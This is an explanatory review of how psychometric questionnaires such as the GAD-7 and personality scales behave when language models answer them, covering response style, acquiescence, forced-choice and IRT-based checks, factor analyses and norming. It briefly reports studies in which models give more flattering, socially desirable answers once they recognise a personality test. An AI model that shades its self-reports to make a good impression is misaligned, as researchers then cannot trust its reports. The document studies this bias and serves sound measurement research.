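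Meyer and colleagues estimated the share of the differences between test-takers that is due to response style. In their model, this share is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between test-takers' average answers on ordinary items and on reverse-keyed ones. For neuroticism, r was +0.68 among language models, which gives a share of 84%, and −0.82 among people, which gives 9%. Across five personality traits, the share was 81% to 90% for language models and 9% to 16% for people.

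These are shares of the differences between models, so they do not mean that 84% of any one answer is style. Style would also account for most of the differences if developers had trained every model to be about equally calm, because there would be few trait differences to find. But the models' estimated trait levels clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, as they would if the answers ignored the items' content. Larger open models were only slightly less affected than small ones. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less affected. On neuroticism, their typical response style was between one and two times as strong as the typical person's.

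### GAD-7 totals of exactly 7

The simplest response style is to give every item the same answer, and on a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items this produces very recognisable totals.

| Answer to every item | GAD-7 total | PHQ-9 total |
|---|---|---|
| "Not at all" (0) | 0, minimal | 0, minimal |
| "Several days" (1) | 7, mild | 9, mild |
| "More than half the days" (2) | 14, moderate | 18, moderately severe |
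| "Nearly every day" (3) | 21, severe | 27, severe |

A model that always picks the second-highest option screens positive on both questionnaires without distinguishing between any two symptoms.

Of the 14 GAD-7 totals in the first PsAIch study, five were 0, five were 7, and the other four were 12, 15, 16 and 19. The 7s were the only totals in the mild band (5 to 9), and they came from all three companies' products. This is the pattern to expect if the models had answered "several days", which scores 1, to all seven items. It does not prove that they did, because 1,127 other combinations of answers also add up to 7.

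Separating response style from reported symptoms requires the answers to individual items. Khadangi and colleagues say their released data include 700 GAD-7 item records, but these come from the later four-frame experiment, whose sessions were separate from those that produced the original scores. The answers in that experiment were not entirely uniform, since all three model families gave their highest ratings to worry and difficulty relaxing under the warm and cognitive-therapy frames. But the average item scores under these frames were 1.9 and 2.0, so a model that answered "more than half the days" (scored as 2) to every item would have had nearly the same total.

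Even seven answers of "several days" could reflect either the model's habit of choosing that option or its portrayal of a character with mild symptoms of every kind. Adding items with the opposite meaning would help to separate the two.

Giving the same answer to every item cannot explain the most extreme PsAIch scores. Five of the 16 statements in the Penn State Worry Questionnaire are reverse-keyed, so always choosing the highest answer gives 60, and always choosing the lowest gives 36. ChatGPT scored 80 in one format and 16 in the other, and Gemini also reached 80. If the researchers scored the items correctly, those models must have distinguished statements about worrying from statements about not worrying. This looks more like playing a role consistently than favoring one end of the scale. Four of the less extreme worry scores, from 46 to 51, are close to the 48 that comes from always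 choosing the middle answer.

### Whether models lean towards "yes" or "no"

Researchers disagree about which way models lean. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found a lean towards agreement when they compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with about a million people on a 50-item personality questionnaire. The models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. To measure this, the researchers scored all the items in the same direction and subtracted the average for the reverse-keyed items from the average for the others. The gap was close to zero for the average person, 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 points for the other two models. GPT-4's gap was larger than 89% of people's, which is not unusual enough to rule out chance.

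A tendency to agree raises one average and lowers the other, so a gap of 1.5 points corresponds to a shift of 0.75 points per item on the five-point scale. The same proportional shift on a four-point scale would add 3.9 points to the GAD-7 total and 5.1 to the PHQ-9 total. For GPT-4, it would add 1.6 and 2.0 points, respectively.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, instead concluded that the models he tested favour the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. He gave five models, including GPT-4o, questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid. He asked each question in several forms, one of which named both options without using "yes" or "no". In English, every model chose "no" more often when he turned the question into a yes/no one, but he found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

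His counts also fit another explanation. These are GPT-4o's answers to the 3,394 English questions, with the contract question as an example of the wording:

| Form of the question | Answers of "no" | Answers that reject the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Valid" or "void"? | (not an option) | 1,265 |
| Is this clause valid? | 2,145 | 2,145 |
| Do you agree that this clause is valid? | 1,977 | 1,977 |
| Do you disagree that this clause is valid? | 1,476 | 1,918 |

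In the last row, GPT-4o said "no" less often than its earlier judgments required. Answering "no" to that question accepts that the clause is valid, which GPT-4o did 2,129 times when it could choose between the two options but only 1,476 times here. Braun counts the row as a bias towards "no" because 1,476 is more than the 1,265 "yes" answers. In all three yes/no forms, GPT-4o rejected the claim more often than when it chose between the options, as did the other four models. This would be the reverse of acquiescence, not a preference for a word. Some of the extra rejections were also correct, since these questions have right answers.

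Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found that some models favour "yes" and others favour "no". They asked 29 models simple logic questions, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. For each model, they calculated accuracy separately for questions where "yes" was correct and where "no" was correct, then took the lower of the two. A model that always answers "yes" scores zero on this measure, even if "yes" is usually right. Only nine models beat chance, and some of the others strongly favoured one answer. Hasan and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions and found that the models generally did not reproduce human response biases. Only 176 of those questions concerned acquiescence, according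 to Braun, and many used phrases such as "wouldn't you say", which can make both "yes" and "no" ambiguous.

The choice of models may explain much of the disagreement. Larger samples suggest that models lean both ways, so one study of three models and another of five could easily find opposite leanings. Among the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested, some leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. *Probable but Not Valid* reports that some models in one class shifted towards agreement by up to 3.54 human standard deviations, while others in the same class shifted slightly the other way.

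The tasks also differ. "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" have no right answer, and a model can find support for both in its own behaviour. A claim about a contract can be checked, and a model that looks for faults will tend to reject it. The answer format may matter too, because a model can express mild agreement by choosing 4 out of 5, while a yes/no question forces a choice. Testing these explanations would require giving the same models both tasks in both formats.

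These results don't show how a model would answer the GAD-7, whose options are frequencies. A preference for "no" may not carry over to "not at all". Meyer and colleagues found that a model's style was more stable within one questionnaire than across different kinds of test. A researcher who wants to correct a clinical score for style therefore has to measure the style on similar items, in the same format and under the same frame.

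### Answers that make a good impression

The best-known evidence of social desirability bias in language models comes from models that their developers have long since replaced. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire and varied how many questions each prompt contained. When GPT-4 saw 20 questions at once instead of one, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale, and its scores on the other four traits, which are more desirable, rose. The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations. Going from one question to ten produced an average change of 0.98 human standard deviations in Llama 3 and 0.29 in Claude 3 Haiku.

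Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models identifying the questions as a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could do this with over 90% accuracy from five questions. Telling GPT-4 what the test was had about the same effect as showing it five questions. The shift also persisted when the questions were paraphrased or reordered. When GPT-4 was given one question at a time, its average scores on all five traits were between 2.87 and 3.64, fairly close to the midpoint. Part of the change may therefore be a move from noncommittal answers to definite ones that fit the ideal of a pleasant and capable assistant.

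Later work supports the general finding with newer models and a different method. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) had nine models play 50 invented people with known personalities. Each model answered once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. The instructions to impress substantially shifted every model's scores on ordinary rating scales. This shows how easily models can improve their image on such a test when told to, but not how often they do so unprompted.

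The PsAIch results fit this account only in part. ChatGPT's worry score fell when it received the whole questionnaire, much as GPT-4's neuroticism score did, but Gemini's rose. Models in the therapy frames also scored high on a GAD-7 that they recognised. Recognising a test may lead a model to give the answers that suit its role. For an ordinary assistant, those are usually the flattering answers.

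### Balanced keying

The oldest remedy is to give a questionnaire equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed items, so that a tendency to agree or to prefer one answer cancels out. *Probable but Not Valid* reports that the models' average answers were closer to people's on ordinary items than on reverse-keyed items, which the models agreed with too much. A questionnaire with only ordinary items, like the GAD-7, would therefore make the models look more like people than they are.

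Balanced keying does not remove social desirability. A test-taker who wants to look calm will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", as a calm person would. In the formula, this changes the trait part but not the style part. Meyer and colleagues therefore doubt that social desirability explains the large style component they found, and a score that is free of style in their sense may still be too flattering. However, Salecha and colleagues found that reversing all their items cut the shift from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. Their reversed items contained negations, so the models may just have been worse at identifying the flattering answer.

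Averaging also doesn't remove the effect of avoiding the ends of the scale. If a very calm person would answer 1 and 5 to the two example items, someone just as calm who avoids the ends would answer 2 and 4. Both items then give a neuroticism score of 2 instead of the correct 1, so their average is also 2.

A balanced GAD-7 would also be a new questionnaire, without the evidence that supports the cutoff of 10. Meyer and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative: keeping the items unchanged and reversing the response scale for half of them. This might cancel a preference for the first option or for high numbers, but nobody has yet tested it. Reversing the scale for every item did not solve the problem in their data.

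### Forced choice

A forced-choice questionnaire asks which of two statements fits better, so a test-taker can't agree with everything. If the statements are equally flattering, the test-taker also can't look better by choosing one over the other. Okada and colleagues built a personality test with 30 such pairs. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement was on a nine-point scale, then paired statements about different traits whose ratings differed by at most 0.18 points. The models being tested answered on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". Telling them to make a good impression shifted these scores much less than it shifted scores from ordinary rating scales, and the forced-choice scores still largely recovered the personalities the researchers had assigned. How well the method worked varied by model.

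Forced-choice answers are harder to score than ratings. If each trait is scored by how often a test-taker picks it, everyone's scores add up to the same total, so a higher score on one trait means a lower score on another. These scores can be used to rank a person's traits, but not to tell whether that person has more of a trait than someone else. Okada and colleagues avoided this problem by using item response theory (IRT), which estimates the trait levels that would make the observed choices most likely.

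Symptoms would be harder to measure this way. A clinical cutoff depends on their overall severity, which comparisons between symptoms measure least well. Suppose an item asks whether "trouble relaxing" or "poor appetite" fits better. A test-taker with neither problem would choose the middle of the scale, and so would one with both problems nearly every day. An IRT model can tell these two test-takers apart only if other items pair statements that relate to the trait differently, such as a symptom and a sign of good health, and those pairs are hard to match for desirability.

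### Separating style from individuality statistically

A model's answers may contain stable differences that are not style, and finding them takes far more data than a questionnaire provides. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 dimensions, such as how pleasant, exciting or moral each word is. With five repetitions, this produced 74.9 million ratings. They then split the variation into four parts:

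- what the models agree on about each word, which accounted for 32.1% on average;
- each model's general tendency to give high or low ratings;
- each model's own view of particular words, which accounted for 16.9%;
- noise, meaning differences between repetitions.

They call the third part machine individuality. On all 14 dimensions, it was clearly larger than chance would produce. It was also consistent, because a model's unusual ratings on one dimension were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the others than from other models' unusual ratings. This is good evidence that models differ in more than their use of the scale. But machine individuality's share ranged from 34.0% for how masculine or feminine a word seems to 4.8% for how pleasant it seems, and pleasantness is probably the dimension closest to mood.

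The same calculation would fail on the GAD-7. The calculation treats a model's overall tendency to give high ratings as bias, which is reasonable for thousands of unrelated words. But the GAD-7 covers only seven symptoms of anxiety, and a model that was truly more anxious than the others would also rate them all higher. The calculation would remove this difference, which the questionnaire is supposed to measure. It would keep only the profile of symptoms, such as more worry than irritability, which does not affect whether the total reaches 10.

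### Validity scales for models

The MMPI personality questionnaire includes validity scales that detect careless, exaggerated or overly favourable answers. Clinicians read these scales first and do not interpret the rest of the profile if the scores are too high. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapted this idea to models' reports of their own confidence. Twenty models worked through 524 tasks. After most answers, each model decided whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet that it was correct.

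Cacioli calculated six indices from these decisions, modelled on scales in the current MMPI and a similar questionnaire. One, based on an MMPI scale for claims of unlikely virtue, is the share of wrong answers a model keeps. If a model keeps 95% or more, its confidence counts as uninformative. Another index detects models that withdraw correct answers more often than wrong ones. Four of the 20 models failed: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B. As a separate check, Cacioli correlated each model's decision to keep an answer with whether the answer was right. The average correlation was 0.18 for the 16 models that passed and −0.20 for the four that failed. DeepSeek-R1, at −0.80, accounts for nearly all of the negative average, and the other three were close to zero.

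The indices catch extreme styles better than mild ones. Cacioli also tested invented response patterns, including one that passed despite keeping 80% of answers at random, so its decisions contained no information about which answers were right. The correlation check can catch such cases, but it needs many tasks.

This is harder to apply to clinical questionnaires, because they have no answer key. Cacioli could compare confidence with correctness because the tasks had right answers, but no key can show whether a model has trouble relaxing. Some indices do not need one, such as the share of items that receive the same answer. But on the GAD-7, this index would flag every healthy person who answers "not at all" seven times, along with every model that gives that answer regardless of the question. The MMPI has hundreds of items on many subjects, so giving the same answer throughout is a clear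 warning sign. A seven-item questionnaire would need extra items, some opposite in meaning to the originals and some as controls, given in the same session and under the same frame.

The thresholds would also have to be based on models' scores. In the study by Fedorinina and colleagues, 18 of 22 models had raised scores on a lie scale made for people. Strictly applying the human threshold would exclude most of the sample and could not show which of those 18 models had distorted their symptom answers the most.

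## Testing whether the items still form the same scale

Even if a language model's response style is mild, adding up its seven GAD-7 answers still needs justification, because a total is meaningful only if every item reflects the same underlying quantity. Psychologists express this condition as a measurement model, a statistical account of how that quantity produces the answers. If the measurement model that holds for people fails for language models, a total of 10 means something different for a language model than for a person.

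### From a trait to a total

A common measurement model for ratings like those on the GAD-7 is the graded response model, which belongs to item response theory (IRT). *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026), which applies it to survey answers, gives it in this form:

P(answer ≥ k | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

Here θ is the latent trait, such as anxiety. Researchers usually scale it to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference group. The number k is the score for an answer, from 1 for "several days" to 3 for "nearly every day". Each item has three thresholds, b₁, b₂ and b₃. For example, a test-taker whose θ equals b₂ has an even chance of scoring 2 or more on that item. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply these chances rise with θ.

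The thresholds need not be evenly spaced. Moving from "not at all" to "several days" may represent a different increase in severity than moving from "more than half the days" to "nearly every day", although both add one point. *SIGMA* (2026), a system that estimates the severity of depression from clinical interviews, uses the graded response model partly for this reason.

An invented questionnaire has seven identical items, each with a discrimination of 2 and thresholds of 0, 1 and 2. A person with a θ of 1 has an 88% chance of scoring at least 1 on an item, a 50% chance of scoring at least 2 and a 12% chance of scoring 3. These chances add up to an expected score of 1.5 points per item, or 10.5 points across all seven. The expected total is 4.5 at a θ of 0 and 16.5 at a θ of 2. Because the expected total rises with θ, a higher total is evidence of more anxiety.

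This reasoning makes four assumptions:

- The items reflect one latent trait.
- Answers are unrelated to each other once the trait level is known, which is called local independence.
- More of the trait makes higher answers more likely.
- Each item has the same discrimination and thresholds in every group that the researcher compares.

### How a language model can break these assumptions

In the four-frame experiment by Khadangi and colleagues, scores on all seven GAD-7 items rose when the prompt cast the model as a therapy client. Pooling the sessions in one analysis would produce a strong common factor, but that factor would mostly reflect the frame, so finding it does not show that the factor is anxiety.

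Local independence fails most obviously when the model answers all the items in one session, because it computes each answer partly from the earlier ones. Suppose a model with a θ of 1 answers the first item of the invented questionnaire as the formula predicts and then repeats that answer for the other six. Its total is then no more informative than a single item. The average total is still 10.5, but the only possible totals are 0, 7, 14 and 21, with probabilities of 12%, 38%, 38% and 12%. If the answers were independent, about four fifths of the totals would fall between 8 and 13.

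People's answers do not fully satisfy local independence either. In *The Average Patient*, researchers fitted the graded response model to PHQ-9 answers from a large US health survey and used it to generate artificial respondents. These were as varied as real people but lacked the extra tendency of bodily symptoms to occur together. A language model should therefore be compared with the human pattern of dependence, not with perfect independence. The researchers also compared how symptoms were correlated among test-takers with equal totals. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern as in the survey, samples of real people scored 0.53 to 0.77 and simulated patients scored 0.13 to 0.61. Sixteen of the 17 models resembled the survey less than the real samples did.

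Asking each item in a new session prevents a model from copying its earlier answers, but the model can still react to wording that items share. Two GAD-7 items mention worrying. If a developer has trained a model to deny that it worries, both answers will be low, even if the model reports trouble relaxing.

Shared reactions can also extend across questionnaires. Plisiecki and colleagues found one dominant dimension in 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires. They sent each item in a separate request, so earlier answers in the conversation cannot have produced it. Scores on 32 of the questionnaires, including ones on empathy, mindfulness and making a good impression, correlated with the dimension more strongly than 0.5 in either direction. The researchers also asked three psychology interns to rate nearly 300 items without seeing the models' answers. Items about inner life tended to be positively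 related to the dimension, and socially desirable items negatively. Six rated properties together explained only 22.1% of the differences in how items related to it. Still, a model's readiness to claim inner experiences could affect its scores on many questionnaires at once.

The assumption that more of the trait leads to higher answers is harder to check. Suppose a developer trained a model to describe itself as calm whenever a conversation became distressing. If the model had a state resembling anxiety, its answers on an anxiety questionnaire might fall as that state grew stronger. Testing for this would require a measure of the state that did not depend on the questionnaire. With the questionnaire alone, a researcher can check only whether each item rises with the total of the others.

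### The same total at different trait levels

The assumption about equal item parameters is a form of measurement invariance, which requires test-takers with the same trait level to answer alike whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues, who made the comparison with a robot arm's pulse, use a formal definition that can be written as:

P(answers | θ, group) = P(answers | θ)

Measurement invariance means that, at a given trait level, whether the test-taker is a person or a language model does not change the predicted answers to the items. Psychologists usually test this in stages, each stricter than the last.

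| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which trait | Further testing, but no comparison of scores |
| Metric | Also how strongly each item reflects the trait | Comparing how the trait relates to other measures |
| Scalar (threshold invariance for ordered answers) | Also the trait level at which each answer becomes likely | Comparing the groups' average trait levels |

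*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats direct comparisons between groups as uninterpretable until the last level of measurement invariance holds. The GAD-7 has ordered answers, so the thresholds between adjacent answers have to match across groups.

If every threshold in the invented questionnaire were 0.5 lower for language models than for people, the models would choose higher answers than people with the same trait level.

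| θ | Expected total for a person | Expected total for a model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 13.7 |
| 1.5 | 13.7 | 16.5 |

A person with an expected total of 10.5 has a trait level (θ) of 1, but a model with the same expected total has a θ of 0.5. With the same items and scoring, a person at a θ of 0.5 would reach a cutoff of 10 in about one attempt in six, and a model at that θ would reach it in about two out of three.

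Researchers could correct for the shift if they knew its size, but a difference in discrimination would be harder to correct. If the thresholds were the same but discrimination was 0.5 for models and 2 for people, a model's expected total would be 8.0 at a θ of 0 and 13.0 at a θ of 2, while a person's would be 4.5 and 16.5. Totals would overstate anxiety in calm models and understate it in anxious ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points could not correct both.

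A uniform shift in thresholds is easy to correct in principle but impossible to detect from the answers alone, because lowering every threshold by 0.5 has the same effect on the answers as raising every model's anxiety by 0.5. Invariance tests can detect items that shift by different amounts, such as the PHQ-9's sleep item in a model that truthfully denies sleeping. But to measure the shifts, researchers have to assume that some items work the same way in people and language models, and no evidence yet identifies any. A failed test is therefore a good reason not to compare totals, but every item could have shifted together without causing a failure.

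### Factor analyses of models' answers

Researchers usually test the configural level first, using factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Confirmatory factor analysis tests a grouping specified in advance, while exploratory factor analysis looks for groupings in the answers without specifying one first. Most of these studies on language models use personality or work-related questionnaires, not clinical ones.

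*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared 365 people in the UK with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo on two questionnaires. The HEXACO-60 measures six personality traits with ten items each, and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale covers psychopathy, cruelty and two forms of entitlement.

GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. On the dark-traits questionnaire, the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had too little in common to justify looking for factors. On the HEXACO-60, the confirmatory analysis produced invalid correlations above 1 between traits for GPT-3.5 Turbo and did not reach a solution for GPT-4.

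Peereboom and colleagues ran an exploratory factor analysis on people's HEXACO-60 answers and found factors that largely matched the intended traits. The factors from the models' answers were mostly arbitrary. The first consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, a pattern that could result from a tendency to agree. Because the temperature had varied between runs, the researchers collected another 401 responses from each model at each of ten fixed temperatures, but they still found no sensible structure.

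The total scores alone would have given a different impression. Honesty and humility should correlate negatively with the dark traits, and among people the correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-4's ranged from −0.22 to −0.24, which a researcher might have taken as evidence that the questionnaires worked. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were about +0.4. That model also scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which would look alarming to anyone who had not checked whether the items still formed the same scale.

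The human answers did not fit the intended HEXACO structure well either, scoring 0.75 on the comparative fit index, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. This partly supports the objection in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* that human groups often fail such tests too. That objection applies to a fixed pass mark, but Peereboom and colleagues also compared the human and model answers directly. People's answers departed somewhat from the expected structure, while the models' answers barely resembled it. The larger weakness of the study is that all three models are old and come from one company.

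Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė simulated Lithuanian employees with 37 newer and more varied models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Each model answered for 100 employees. The four questionnaires had 68 items in 12 subscales, covering work performance, engagement at work, attitudes to change and engagement with change.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked whether the subscales were distinguishable by calculating the ratio of correlations between items from different subscales to correlations between items from the same subscale. If the ratio reaches 0.85, the two subscales are too similar to count as separate measures. On average, 67% of the models' subscale pairs failed this test, compared with 33% of the real employees' pairs. Mistral Large 3 failed on 11 of 12 pairs, and only Qwen 3.5 397B did as well as the employees. The failures among employees suggest that the questionnaires themselves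 account for some of the overlap.

The models did better on some questionnaires than others. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured how closely the links between items and factors matched those in people, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They then shuffled the item labels to see what score would occur by chance.

| Questionnaire | Average match with people | Average match by chance | Models that beat chance |
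|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Engagement at work | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

For work performance, the analysis produced no valid solution for the other seven models. The highest average match, for engagement at work, is not impressive when compared with chance. The work-performance result is good evidence that models can reproduce part of a human structure when they simulate people.

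Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest two causes for the overlap between subscales. A model may turn a profile into one general impression, such as "hardworking", and apply it to every item. It may also choose a point on the scale early in the session and reuse it for items with similar wording. They have not tested either explanation, because they calculated these results only for sessions with all the items in one prompt. A similar process on clinical questionnaires would let a general impression of a distressed client raise both the GAD-7 and the PHQ-9. High scores on the two would then be one finding counted twice. (Anxiety and depression often occur together in people too, so the relevant question is whether the overlap is greater in models.)

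### Why high internal consistency can hide the problem

When items have equal variances, Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, depends only on the number of items, K, and their average correlation, r:

alpha = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

Seven items with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 0.88. Copied answers, the prompt, or response style can raise alpha even when the items don't share a trait. Alpha can also be high when the items measure two unrelated traits. For example, if 18 items form two sets of nine, with correlations of 0.6 within each set and zero between them, alpha is still 0.88.

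Pooling sessions from different frames can raise alpha even further. Suppose a model answers "not at all" to every GAD-7 item in half its sessions, as in the neutral frame, and averages about 1.9 points per item in the other half, as in the therapy frames. Suppose also that each item has a standard deviation of 0.6 in the therapy sessions and that the items are uncorrelated within each frame. Alpha across all the sessions would still be about 0.97.

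Real studies have found the same mismatch between consistency and structure. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that alpha was higher for models than for people in 79% of model-subscale pairs, even though the models' subscales overlapped more. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues that gave a personality questionnaire to three models. The models' answers fit the human structure far too poorly to be acceptable, even where alpha looked good.

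### Finding a sample of respondents

All these analyses need many respondents whose trait levels differ. For the GAD-7, the graded response model has 28 item parameters (one discrimination and three thresholds for each of the seven items), and one language model's seven answers are too few to estimate them. Researchers can build a larger sample from many runs, personas or language models, and their choice affects what they can conclude.

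Repeated runs of one model are the easiest data to collect. But if a researcher uses the same prompt and settings throughout and asks each item in a new session, the answers are independent random draws, so items will be uncorrelated across runs, apart from chance, whatever the model is like. If the researcher asks all the items in one session, correlations can appear, but they may arise because earlier answers influence later ones. Neither design can reveal a trait that stays constant from run to run, just as measuring one person's height repeatedly cannot show how height varies between people.

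Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis would not work if a model is one individual rather than a population, but argue that honesty and the dark traits should still be negatively correlated. This argument has the same weakness as the GPT-4 example from Sühr and colleagues, which also treated one model's runs as separate people. Their results are strong evidence against treating runs as a human-like population, but weaker evidence that models have no stable traits.

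Prompting a model with many personas gives the most favourable results. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested 18 models with two personality questionnaires and 11 tests of related characteristics. As *LMLPA* (2024) explains, they added persona descriptions to the prompts to generate many different sets of answers from each model. They then checked whether the scores were reliable, whether the two questionnaires agreed about each trait, and whether the traits were related to the other characteristics as theory predicts. Some models passed these checks under specific prompts, especially larger models trained to follow instructions.

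This is good evidence that a model can portray different people consistently. It is weaker evidence about the model's own traits, because the differences between respondents come from the personas. A model given a description of an outgoing person should describe that person as outgoing on both questionnaires. Peereboom and colleagues also object that validity checks based on total scores can miss a faulty structure, as the GPT-4 correlations in their own study would have done. They used no personas, so their criticism does not show that the persona results are wrong. Settling this would require a factor analysis of the persona answers. The closest evidence, from Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, is mixed.

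*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) proposes replacing the written persona description with a continuous numerical setting trained to match people's trait scores. It then compares the factor structure of the simulated population with that of real people. This method could produce better simulated respondents, but matching factor structures would not validate the questionnaire for a model answering as itself.

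A sample of many models is the most suitable for testing whether one model is more anxious than another, because that question is about differences between models. But there are few models, and 50 would give only rough estimates of 28 parameters. Models are also not independent, since developers train them on similar text and release several versions of each. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that the simulated employees from two models typically resembled each other about as closely as those from a typical model resembled real employees.

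Related models can still differ widely. On the dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found, scores ranged from about −10 to 8, with GPT-5.4-Pro at −10.3 and GPT-5.4 at 1.4. Missing answers also cause problems. To estimate how items were related within each questionnaire, Plisiecki and colleagues used only models that had answered every item, which left fewer than five models in four of their 135 analyses. A clinical version of the study would exclude models that decline to report symptoms, as Claude did in the PsAIch sessions, so its results would describe only the models that answered.

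### Item response theory and clinical questionnaires

Researchers have fitted an IRT model to language models' answers to a clinical questionnaire, but the language models were role-playing people. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a conference paper from April 2026, had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude answer the CES-D, a depression questionnaire, as people from different demographic groups. It used the generalised partial credit model, a close relative of the graded response model, to look for differential item functioning, which occurs when people with the same level of depression answer an item differently depending on their group. Some items worked differently for simulated men and women, but the pattern did not match that in real people. The paper compared simulated groups with each other, so it did not measure whether thresholds differ between people and language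 models.

*The Average Patient* cites Shen and Han (2026), who found that PHQ-9 and GAD-7 items worked differently in four open-weight models than in survey respondents. Okada and colleagues fitted a graded response model to language models' answers to personality items, with 50 invented people as the respondents. No published study appears to have fitted an IRT model to a clinical questionnaire that language models answered as themselves. It is therefore unknown whether models' thresholds for reporting symptoms are higher or lower than people's, or whether the graded response model fits models' answers.

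One method uses item parameters already estimated from people, so it doesn't need a sample of models. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, applied it to 18 open models and US school tests in reading, history and economics. For each question, an IRT model fitted to students' answers predicted the chance that an average student would answer correctly. They compared this with the probability that the language model assigned to the correct answer. They first adjusted each language model's confidence to match the students as closely as possible, so the results are a best case. The correlations were still mostly weak, and some were negative for fourth-grade history, where some models were more confident on questions that students found harder. The students' actual results correlated almost perfectly with the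 IRT model's predictions.

A researcher could do something similar with the GAD-7 by taking thresholds estimated from people, recording the probability a model gives to each answer, and checking whether any single value of θ reproduces the probabilities for all seven items. If none does, the human scale does not describe that model's answers, and the researcher should not convert the model's total score into a level of anxiety. If one value fits well, the model answers like a person with that level of anxiety, but it would also do so if it were convincingly playing such a person.

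## Building norms from models

If the human scale does not describe a model's answers, researchers can use model-specific norming, which compares the model's scores with other models' scores or with its own usual scores. The first comparison is similar to the MMPI's T-scores, which compare a person's scores with those of other people.

Building norms from models is not established practice. In their review of the field, Ye and colleagues call norming "significantly underdeveloped" and report that researchers usually give raw scores without context, apply human norms, or compare only the few models they happened to test. Nobody has defined the population of models that a norm should describe.

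### Comparing a model with other models

A norm based on a group of models takes five steps:

1. Choose the reference models and record their exact versions.
2. Fix the protocol, including the items, answer format, frame, temperature and treatment of refusals.
3. Give each model the questionnaire many times and average its totals, so that each model contributes one number.
4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of those numbers.
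5. Test the new model under the same protocol and convert its average to a T-score.

Suppose 20 reference models average 4 points on the GAD-7, with a standard deviation of 3. A new model that averages 10 has a T-score of 70, two standard deviations above the group's mean. This result does not depend on whether models can be anxious, but it does assume that they use the answer scale in the same way. That assumption is doubtful because the 56 models Meyer and colleagues studied differed in response style.

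The formula also fails when nearly every model gives the same answers. In the neutral frame of the experiment by Khadangi and colleagues, one product version averaged 0.2 points on the GAD-7 and the other four averaged zero. As a reference group, these five versions have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.09. A new model averaging one point would get a T-score of 157. In such cases it is better to report the raw scores and the model's rank.

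### MMPI norms from 41 models

The fullest attempt so far is *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025), which adapted the 567-statement MMPI, using 15 of its content scales, including anxiety and depression, and three validity scales. It based the norms on language models because average scale scores differed too much between models and people.

The models answered as invented people. The researchers took 100 short character descriptions from an existing dataset, with details such as a job or a favourite band, and added one or more sentences about a psychological trait at one of three strengths. For depression, the strongest version began "I feel like I have severe depression", and the opposite version described someone who is always in a good mood. Combining the 100 descriptions with 15 scales and three strengths gave each model 4,500 characters to play, plus the original 100.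 The model marked each statement true or false in a separate request, at a temperature of zero.

The researchers pooled the answers of 41 models, with and without the added traits, and calculated a mean and standard deviation for each scale. They report a total of 135,000 sets of answers. If all 41 models had played all 4,500 characters, the total would have been 184,500, so some models apparently contributed fewer sets than others.

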